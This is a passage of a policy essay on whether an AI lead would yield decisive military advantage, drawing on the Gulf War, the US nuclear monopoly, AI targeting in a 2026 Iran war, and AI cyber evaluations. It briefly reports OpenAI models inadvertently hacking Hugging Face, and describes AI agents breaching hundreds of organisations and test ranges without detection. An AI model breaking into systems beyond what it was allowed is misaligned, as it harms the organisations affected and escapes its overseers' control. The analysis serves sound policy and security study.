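The argument also applies less to an AI model than to the weapons that use it. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A trained model is written down completely, as a file of numbers. *Situational Awareness* warns that China could steal that file and not need to train its own model. A rival that did so would still have to build the drones, sensors and command networks to use it. Dumbacher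 (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, similarly argues that AGI would be an information technology, which has military effects only once it is integrated with hardware or infrastructure. Complexity therefore adds more to the time a rival needs to field AI-enabled weapons than to the leader's head start in AI.

A rival may not have to copy an innovation to cancel its benefit. Gilli and Gilli accept that countermeasures can do this, though a state that wants to project power far from home will still need the advanced weapons themselves. Better air defences may be enough for a state that only wants to stop an invasion.

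In 2019 they assumed that AI could complement human designers' creativity and intuition but not replace them, and that assumption has not held up well. An AI that automated research would do much of that design work, and it could help a rival work out what the stolen blueprints left out. It could also help the leader build weapons that are even harder to copy. We can't tell from history which effect would be larger.

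### The Gulf War as a model of a decisive lead

*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 war against Iraq to show what a technological lead of twenty or thirty years can do. In a 100-hour ground war, the American-led Coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. It gives figures of 292 Coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, puts Coalition losses at 240 among 795,000 troops, or about one in 3,300. The higher count probably includes accidents. By Biddle's figures, the Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its one-sided victory of 1967. Even the best published forecast was wrong by a factor of three, and some official projections were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200.

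Biddle thinks the usual explanations for the lopsided result fail. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the units that fought back had at least 600 of them, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Better tanks don't explain the result either, since US Marines attacked in tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with modern M1A1 tanks nearly always lost to a mock enemy with simulated T-72s, the tanks of Iraq's Republican Guard. Iraqi incompetence is not enough by itself, since other armies have fought about as badly without losing so lopsidedly.

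His own explanation is that modern technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than such mistakes had ever been. The best evidence comes from the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map, on 26 February 1991. In a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops ran into a Republican Guard brigade. The brigade lost 113 armoured vehicles, including those lost in its failed counterattacks, and Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The sand showed the Americans where the tanks were and did not stop shells. Iraqi observation posts sent no warning. After weeks of air raids, many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for another raid and left their vehicles for the shelters.

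The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that works for the government, reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation and fought it again with different conditions. Biddle reports these results:

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy (as in 1991) | Poor positions and no warning (as in 1991) | 2 |
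| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy, but a strung-out attack | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

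In the simulation, the Iraqis gained almost nothing by correcting one error. When they corrected both, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Technology made an enormous difference, but only when skilled attackers met defenders who made mistakes. Biddle compares technology to a wedge that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between two skilled ones.

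These runs assumed a very skilled defender. In a later reply to critics, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) explains that the simulation gave the Iraqis American standards of performance in everything except the errors that the researchers put in. A simulated army that made neither error therefore fought as well as an American army would with Iraqi equipment, and few countries have an army that skilled.

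Another critic, Daryl Press, had argued that either better technology or better troops would have been enough for a one-sided victory. Biddle replies that he is trying to explain the unprecedentedly low loss rate, not the victory. A government considering a war would care more about the victory, and would probably be delighted with Israel's results in 1967. Biddle's work is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a twenty-year lead, though it does justify doubting that the same lead would crush every opponent as it crushed Iraq.

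Unlike Iraq in 1991, a state that had stopped at a halt threshold would have AI to catch its errors. Software can easily detect that an observation post has gone silent or check whether tanks are visible from the air. If threshold-level AI caught most elementary mistakes, a defector's better AI would have fewer to exploit. However, the defector's AI might find mistakes that no human staff would recognise, and the simulation suggests that one serious error can be enough.

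The comparison with Iraq also leaves out the fielding stage. The Coalition led in weapons that its armies already owned and had practised with for years. The M1 tank entered service in 1980, and Gilli and Gilli note that the flight-control software of the F-117 stealth aircraft grew out of more than twenty years of work. Even with that preparation, the victory in 1991 got Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten retaliation.

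### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Situational Awareness compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb and predicts that those who have it will completely dominate those who don't. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949.

For most of that time, the United States had few bombs to use. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) counts two in the stockpile at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. None was assembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. Through 1948, the air force had only about thirty aircraft adapted to drop them. To calculate the usable window, the lead was 49 months and the fielding time was around three years, even though the United States had already used the weapon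 in war.

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. It also reassured Western Europe while the United States sent most of its wartime army home, and it may have discouraged a Soviet attack, if Stalin was planning one. It did not keep the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe, including through the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none could carry atomic bombs, and an airlift kept the city supplied until he lifted the blockade.

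The American nuclear monopoly also failed to produce an arms agreement on American terms. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the United States would have given up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had theirs, and it refused. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about starting a war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. A large technological lead can thus make a rival more cautious and still win very few concessions.

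Some Americans wanted to use their country's atomic monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The government never tried, for several reasons. It didn't have enough bombs, it knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were, and the Red Army could probably have overrun Western Europe in response. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people, but did not think it would by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing.

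American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Many officials found the idea of starting a preventive war repugnant. NSC 68, a strategy paper written for President Truman in early 1950, rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds and partly because the first blow would probably not be decisive.

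The Soviet atomic bomb programme complicates the argument that complex technology is hard to copy. Spies provided a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a replica. Soviet scientists still needed four years, because they had to find uranium and build reactors and plants to produce the plutonium. Holloway estimates that they would have succeeded in 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying saved them two or three years at most.

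An AI monopoly could be easier to exploit than the American nuclear monopoly was. Once a model exists, its owner can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas the United States had to wait for plutonium to build more bombs. AI could also help with targeting, a problem American planners could not solve in the 1940s. But Russia and China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1945. The United States still held back from attacking the Soviet Union, so fear of nuclear retaliation alone cannot explain its restraint.

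### If AI speeds up adoption itself

In all of these cases, people adopted the new technology by inventing the missing parts, training technicians, rewriting manuals and arguing with admirals. Advanced AI might do some of this work, such as designing complementary equipment and giving ordinary units the technical help for which the British army once needed 158,000 specialists. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote some evidence that new general-purpose technologies have been taking less time to raise productivity.

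AI would help less with building factories or with officers who resist losing authority. By Amdahl's law, if half of a forty-year delay is technical and AI makes that half ten times faster, the delay falls only to 22 years. War can speed up the non-technical half somewhat. It took the First World War, along with several acts of Congress and presidential orders, to turn the US Navy into a force that relied on radio.

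Faster adoption would help both sides, but it could still give the leader a window of military advantage that it would not otherwise have. Suppose the leader in AI is seven months ahead and needs 36 months to field a capability, while the rival needs 48 months to field its own and can counter the leader's after 24. The leader gets no window, because the countermeasure is ready a year before the capability. If both sides fielded their capabilities ten times faster but the countermeasure still took 24 months, the leader would be ready after 3.6 months and the rival after 11.8 (its seven-month lag plus 4.8 months), leaving a window of just over eight months. If the countermeasure also came ten times faster, it would be ready after 2.4 months, before the leader's capability, and there would again be no window.

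The historical record is therefore reassuring only if AI speeds up defence about as much as attack. The histories of electricity and the atomic bomb cannot show whether it would, because neither technology could redesign the countermeasures against it. The delays seen in past cases are least likely to recur in cyber conflict, where defenders can also act quickly, sometimes installing a patch within hours.

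## How armed forces have used AI so far

The United States used AI on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran, and Russia and Ukraine have spent more than four years adapting their drones and jammers in response to each other's. These wars provide more direct evidence of how quickly armed forces can absorb AI than electricity or the atomic bomb does. However, most published figures measure how much people used AI, and very few measure what difference it made.

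### What Claude did inside Maven

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Staff officers planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts intelligence and targeting on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the system to a Pentagon project founded in 2017. By 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images. The software then compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit each target, and a user can order the strike and watch the result.

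Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war on Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that connects Maven's other parts and makes them easier to operate, but does not itself recommend targets. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could ask the combined system for a ranked list of, say, missile batteries, and for a new list once damage reports came in.

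These accounts are compatible if older software found most of the targets and Claude helped people search and sort them. In that case, much of Maven's value would not depend on a frontier model. The best available measurement also suggests this. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, before Claude reached classified networks, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But these were exercises, and doing the same job with fewer people doesn't necessarily mean doing it better.

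Other models may also have been able to do Claude's work. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports a disclosure in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centres. The government argued that the turbines mattered to national security, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's role.

### How many targets AI added

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury in Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the pace also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how long planners have had to prepare. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentions "hundreds of preplanned targets" in *Hegseth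 says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center). Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

The later figures are more informative. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. A White House count that Klare cites reached 13,000 after 38 days. The differences between these totals give the pace in each period:

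| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | About 5,000 | About 420 |
| Days 14–29 | About 5,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30–38 | About 2,000 | About 220 |

According to Manson in GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. The United States struck about 340 targets a day over the whole campaign. Maven's earlier capacity was already almost three times that, so adding language models probably did little to raise the number of targets struck. The models may have helped in other ways, such as redirecting aircraft in flight or choosing more important targets, but nobody has published a measurement of either.

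Figures for use are much easier to find than figures for results. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Maven's peak daily use rose 4,425%, to about 20 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. If Maven had about 80,000 users, as CSIS estimates, that is about 250,000 tokens per user, roughly what a heavy civilian user uses in a day. When Breaking Defense asked what this use had produced in Iran, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

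### What the campaign achieved

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The United States gained local air superiority and damaged or destroyed more than 150 Iranian vessels in a month. But Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region before the bombing stopped on 8 April. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members.

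Much of Iran's arsenal also survived. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) describes classified assessments from early May that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and about 70% of its pre-war missiles, and could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, disputed the published figures and, according to Medill News Service, told senators that Iran had lost 90% of its defence industry and would not be able to rebuild its weapons. Cooper had an interest in a good result, but the intelligence was also uncertain. In November, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reported that American agencies had low confidence in their estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles.

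The surviving launchers matter for the argument about nuclear weapons because Pimpale's disarming strike requires an attacker to destroy a rival's mobile launchers almost at once. If the May assessments are right, the United States left most of Iran's launchers intact after 38 days, despite controlling the air and facing a much weaker opponent. The comparison is imperfect, because the Americans had often found the weapons but lacked the bombs to reach them. The Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for a possible war in Asia, so it sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying the sites, and Iran reopened the entrances. A nuclear attacker would have less trouble with tunnels but would still have to find the launchers that had left them.

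The supply of munitions limited the campaign more than planning did. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles, about ten times what it buys in a year, and about 1,100 stealthy cruise missiles, leaving roughly the same number of the stealthy missiles in stock. It also used more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, about two years' production. Better targeting software could make each missile more effective but could not replace the missiles.

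When fighting resumed in July, American forces bombed for thirteen nights in a row. Cooper then advised that they had mostly run out of designated targets around the strait, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026) cites reports that President Trump paused the strikes because munitions stocks were low and the military judged that the strikes were nearing the limit of their effect. By late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tanker crews dared to use the strait. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

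Speed also made errors harder to catch. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. The building had once belonged to a military base, and the target database was years out of date. Officials blamed human error rather than AI. Still, Manson describes an army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as Maven suggested targets, and someone working that way is unlikely to notice a mistake in old data.

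The war is therefore good evidence that AI can help a strong armed force attack quickly with few staff. It is also evidence that such an advantage may not force even a non-nuclear opponent to give in. It is weaker evidence about AI beyond a halt threshold, because such AI might design or build the missiles that ran short.

### Whether AI is narrowing the American lead

Scharre (2026), a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, argues in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* that drones and AI are eroding American military superiority. Earlier American advantages came from technology rivals could not easily get, such as stealth aircraft, but cheap drones are sold around the world and Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months. Scharre thinks AI spreads faster than any armed force can integrate it, so the advantage goes to whoever adopts it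 best.

In the Gulf, shooting down an Iranian Shahed drone, which costs about $35,000, with a Patriot missile, which costs about $4 million, costs more than 100 times as much as the drone. This ratio could improve quickly. Scharre notes that a Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, which is less than the $35,000 estimate for the Shahed but about double the lowest recent estimate of $7,000. The United States mainly has to build enough Merops interceptors.

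The United States has so far been bad at fielding cheap drones in large numbers. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. A Pentagon programme called Replicator, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's, so the gap comes from procurement habits and the lack of a drone industry, both of which a government could change. Scharre's evidence shows that weaker states can now do more damage to the United States, but not that the American lead is gone, since Iran could not keep American aircraft out of its airspace.

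Scharre thinks computing power will matter as factories did in the industrial age. If two countries have the same model, the one with enough chips to run ten times as many copies has an advantage. A halt on training would leave this difference in place, so the country with more chips would have less reason to cheat and its rival would have more.

### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine, unlike Iran, have each faced an opponent that adapts its technology about as fast as they do. Drones now cause most Russian casualties. Human pilots steer most drones by radio, so both sides learned to jam the signal. Ukraine responded with software that guides a drone through the last few hundred metres after it loses contact. Its long-range drones can also navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Both armies also use drones controlled through a trailing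 optical fibre, which jammers can't affect.

No reliable average exists for how long armed forces take to adapt to an enemy's new weapon. In one example, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, was 70% effective when Ukraine first used it and 6% effective after six weeks of Russian adaptation. Excalibur is not an AI weapon, and Patt probably chose it because its effectiveness fell so steeply.

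American troops had used the same shell since 2007. Russia's countermeasure became a serious problem only after Ukraine started firing the shell at Russian troops, so a capability that stays hidden may keep its value until its first use. Let r be the time a rival needs to react after that first use. The countermeasure then works in month D = F + r, and the formula for the usable window becomes

W = min(L + R − F, r).

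If one side has a seven-month lead, both sides take equally long to field the capability, and the rival takes six weeks to react, the window of advantage lasts six weeks. That might be long enough to land an army on Taiwan. The window shrinks or disappears if the rival learns about the capability early.

Countermeasures can also take much longer than six weeks. Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in the first two years of the war and damaged dozens more, using missiles and drone boats that cost about $300,000 each. Russia never found a countermeasure good enough to regain control of the western Black Sea. On land, by contrast, drones have mostly helped the defender and produced something close to a stalemate. Scharre told Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that neither side could gather troops for an assault without drones spotting them.

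### Obstacles inside the Pentagon

The largest obstacle to American military use of Claude in 2026 was a contract dispute, which took place while Central Command was using Claude in a war. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

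Removing Anthropic's model was hard. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and that putting another model on classified systems took a lot of work. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the Air Force sent contractors a letter in mid-July ordering them to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, the Air Force told them to disregard the order for now. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout, partly to find flaws in the Pentagon's own systems.

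More routine obstacles also slow adoption. Officials must certify that a model is secure before it can run on a military network. According to DefenseScoop, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, named these approvals among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" he wanted to remove, but he was more worried about a shortage of computing power. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing about the projects' status.

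The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar problems in the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and commanders across all the services. Maven is now a central part of that plan. According to CSIS's summary of the GAO's April 2025 report, the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. The services were also duplicating one another's work and had limited knowledge of the lessons from earlier experiments.

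Scharre told Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defence budget. This figure probably understates the effort, because private companies pay to develop the models and the Pentagon only has to buy access. But it suggests that the armed forces have spent little on the training and reorganisation that, judging by history, they will need.

### Obstacles in China's army

China's army, the People's Liberation Army, has not fought a war since 1979, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the Iran campaign. Most of the evidence comes from what Chinese officers and engineers write. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of their articles for a 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The writers complained about poor military data, inadequate sensors and communications networks, and the difficulty of testing AI well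 enough to trust it. American officials have the same complaints. Some writers may have exaggerated to attract funding, and the articles predate the latest AI models.

Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions in combat. Such weaknesses could make AI harder to adopt, because a weak commander may not notice when a machine gives bad advice. They also give China a strong reason to want decision support, which might help its weaker officers most.

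Corruption has disrupted Chinese procurement. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers for taking bribes, and one of them, Li Shangfu, had run the department that buys weapons. According to American experts cited by ChinaTechNews, China is probably years behind in making advanced chips, so its army may struggle to run the best models at scale even when it has them.

The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small civilian drones, which gives China an industry that the United States lacks. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement allows, and that the American problem is institutional rather than technological. Nobody outside China can say with much confidence which army would adopt a new AI capability faster. American planners have very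 little evidence for assuming either that China will be slow or that an authoritarian state can simply order its army to adapt.

### Evidence that adoption is speeding up

The usual reply is that these obstacles are shrinking quickly. Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS applies that rate to the more than 20,000 users Maven had in May 2025 and estimates about 80,000 a year later. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every American combatant command uses the system and that it is spreading to logistics and budgeting. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

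New models also reach the department faster than they used to. A January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. In a story carried by ChinaTechNews, an official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini in four days. By contrast, Project Maven's first algorithms, which the team tried out in Somalia, flickered on and off and marked so many objects that analysts stopped using them. Manson says the technology was "extremely shonky for years after that".

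These figures mostly measure access. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that fewer than half of the department's employees use AI and that the quality of the resulting work is unclear. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a 30-day deadline could slow real adoption, because operators will bypass a model if nobody has worked out when it fails. War also increases use temporarily, so the 45-fold rise in Maven's peak traffic is a poor guide to peacetime use.

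Armed forces can adopt technology very quickly once their leaders care enough. The Pentagon took years to respond seriously to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, it fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. A government that believed AI would decide the next war might make a similar effort.

### A range of fielding times

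These cases suggest very different fielding times for different uses of AI:

| What the force fields | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| A new model in software it already uses | 4 days (Gemini) | 6 months (the time agencies had to replace Claude) |
| Decision support that commanders rely on in war | About 15 months (Claude, from the classified-network announcement to the Iran war) | 6 to 7 years (Maven, from its founding to the exercises that matched the 2003 targeting cell) |
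| New weapons in large numbers | About 18 months (armoured vehicles) | Almost 12 years (major American weapons programmes) |

The twelve-year figure comes from a 2025 Government Accountability Office report, which found that major programmes expected to take that long, on average, to deliver even an initial capability. Those programmes include submarines and combat aircraft, so the figure would be far too long for a simple drone. The fast cases also make adoption look somewhat faster than it is. Integrating Gemini in four days does not mean anyone used it for serious work that week, and the armoured vehicles needed no new science. Claude took 15 months, but it depended on Maven, which had already taken seven years to build.

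A seven-month lead is therefore long enough to put a new model into existing software, but much too short for new weapons. A rival would usually have a year or more to notice and respond to new weapons, but it might get no warning of a better model inside software the other side already used.

A state that secretly broke a halt could not give its forbidden model to 80,000 people, the number who use Maven, and expect nobody to talk. But the 18th Airborne Corps needed only about 20 people to run its targeting cell, and a group of that size can keep a secret. Secrecy would therefore push the state towards work that small teams can do, such as war planning, weapons research and hacking, and away from changing how a whole army fights.

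## Tests and field evidence on AI cyber attack and defence

Slow fielding, the sceptic's best argument, barely applies to hacking, because a hacking tool is software that a small team can run over networks the enemy has already built. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a widely used print-management product at the end of August 2026. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents broke into a real victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

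Half of those victims were schools, and the agents used flaws that had been public for four days, so the case is weak evidence about hardened military networks. But it puts the fielding time F at a few hours. A sceptic must therefore argue that defenders or rivals cancel a cyber advantage quickly, or that cyberattacks achieve little in war even when they work.

AI may already have reached a halt threshold in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its Astra model at a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework applied that label to models that could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A company's label would not itself trigger a halt under a treaty, but it suggests that the 2026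 evidence on hacking comes from AI close to the threshold.

### How Britain's AI Security Institute tests models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In each of its narrow tasks, a model is given one system with a weakness and passes if it retrieves hidden text that it can reach only by exploiting that weakness. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of these tasks by the experience a person would need. Of these, 18 need only a technical person with little security background, 25 need an apprentice, 19 need a practitioner, and 8 need an expert with at least ten years in the field.

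Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert cyber tasks 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 8 months according to AISI's November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to its February 2026 estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The tasks are too short to measure by how much, since the longest takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

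A real intrusion involves many steps, so AISI also uses cyber ranges. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial site.

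| Model | Runs that completed "The Last Ones" | Runs that completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the later Mythos may not be twice as good at "The Last Ones" as the first. The average number of steps completed measures progress more clearly, and it rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with the first Mythos. Both versions of Mythos were still improving when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens a run.

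### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no security staff watching the network and little of the software that would normally detect an intruder, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos can take over small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but that the tests cannot show what would happen on a well-defended one. Detection would matter a lot in a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender, an attacker who made no other mistakes would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time.

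The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The incident shows that AI can break into a real company's systems as well as simulated ones. But Hugging Face was not expecting OpenAI to attack it, while an armed force in a crisis would be watching for attacks.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear whether Mythos was also much better at finding unknown flaws, because companies started spending far more on searching for them at the same time.

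### What defenders did with the same models

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating.

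Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public records. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, and his count may be too low, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Even 421 is less than 2% of the findings. Most of the rest had never reached a maintainer, because people have to check each one first.

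Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, moved far faster. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, and more than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla owns its code, employs engineers who know it and can send updates directly to users. A government would need similar staff and authority to protect its weapons or power grid, but many of the systems it depends on lack both.

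Mozilla had also redesigned part of Firefox earlier to block a whole class of attacks instead of fixing flaws one at a time. In its logs, Mozilla found that Mythos had repeatedly tried such attacks and failed. A good design can therefore hold against a model developed later.

### Whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can find them all. If he is right, a lead in AI hacking loses value as the software improves, and a state that broke a halt to train a better model would have few flaws left to exploit in its rivals' software.

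The evidence conflicts on whether better AI models will keep finding many bugs in heavily tested software. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world. That suggests earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos could find. In Firefox, which engineers had also tested for decades, Opus 4.6 found 22 bugs and Mythos found 271 two versions later. Mozilla had also improved its search methods, so the change of model doesn't explain all of the difference, but many bugs clearly remained for a better search to find.

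Software also keeps changing, and each new version can bring new mistakes. Holley's prediction therefore fits a finished program better than a browser that changes every week. It may fit some weapons well, since their software can stay the same for years.

### Proofs as a defence

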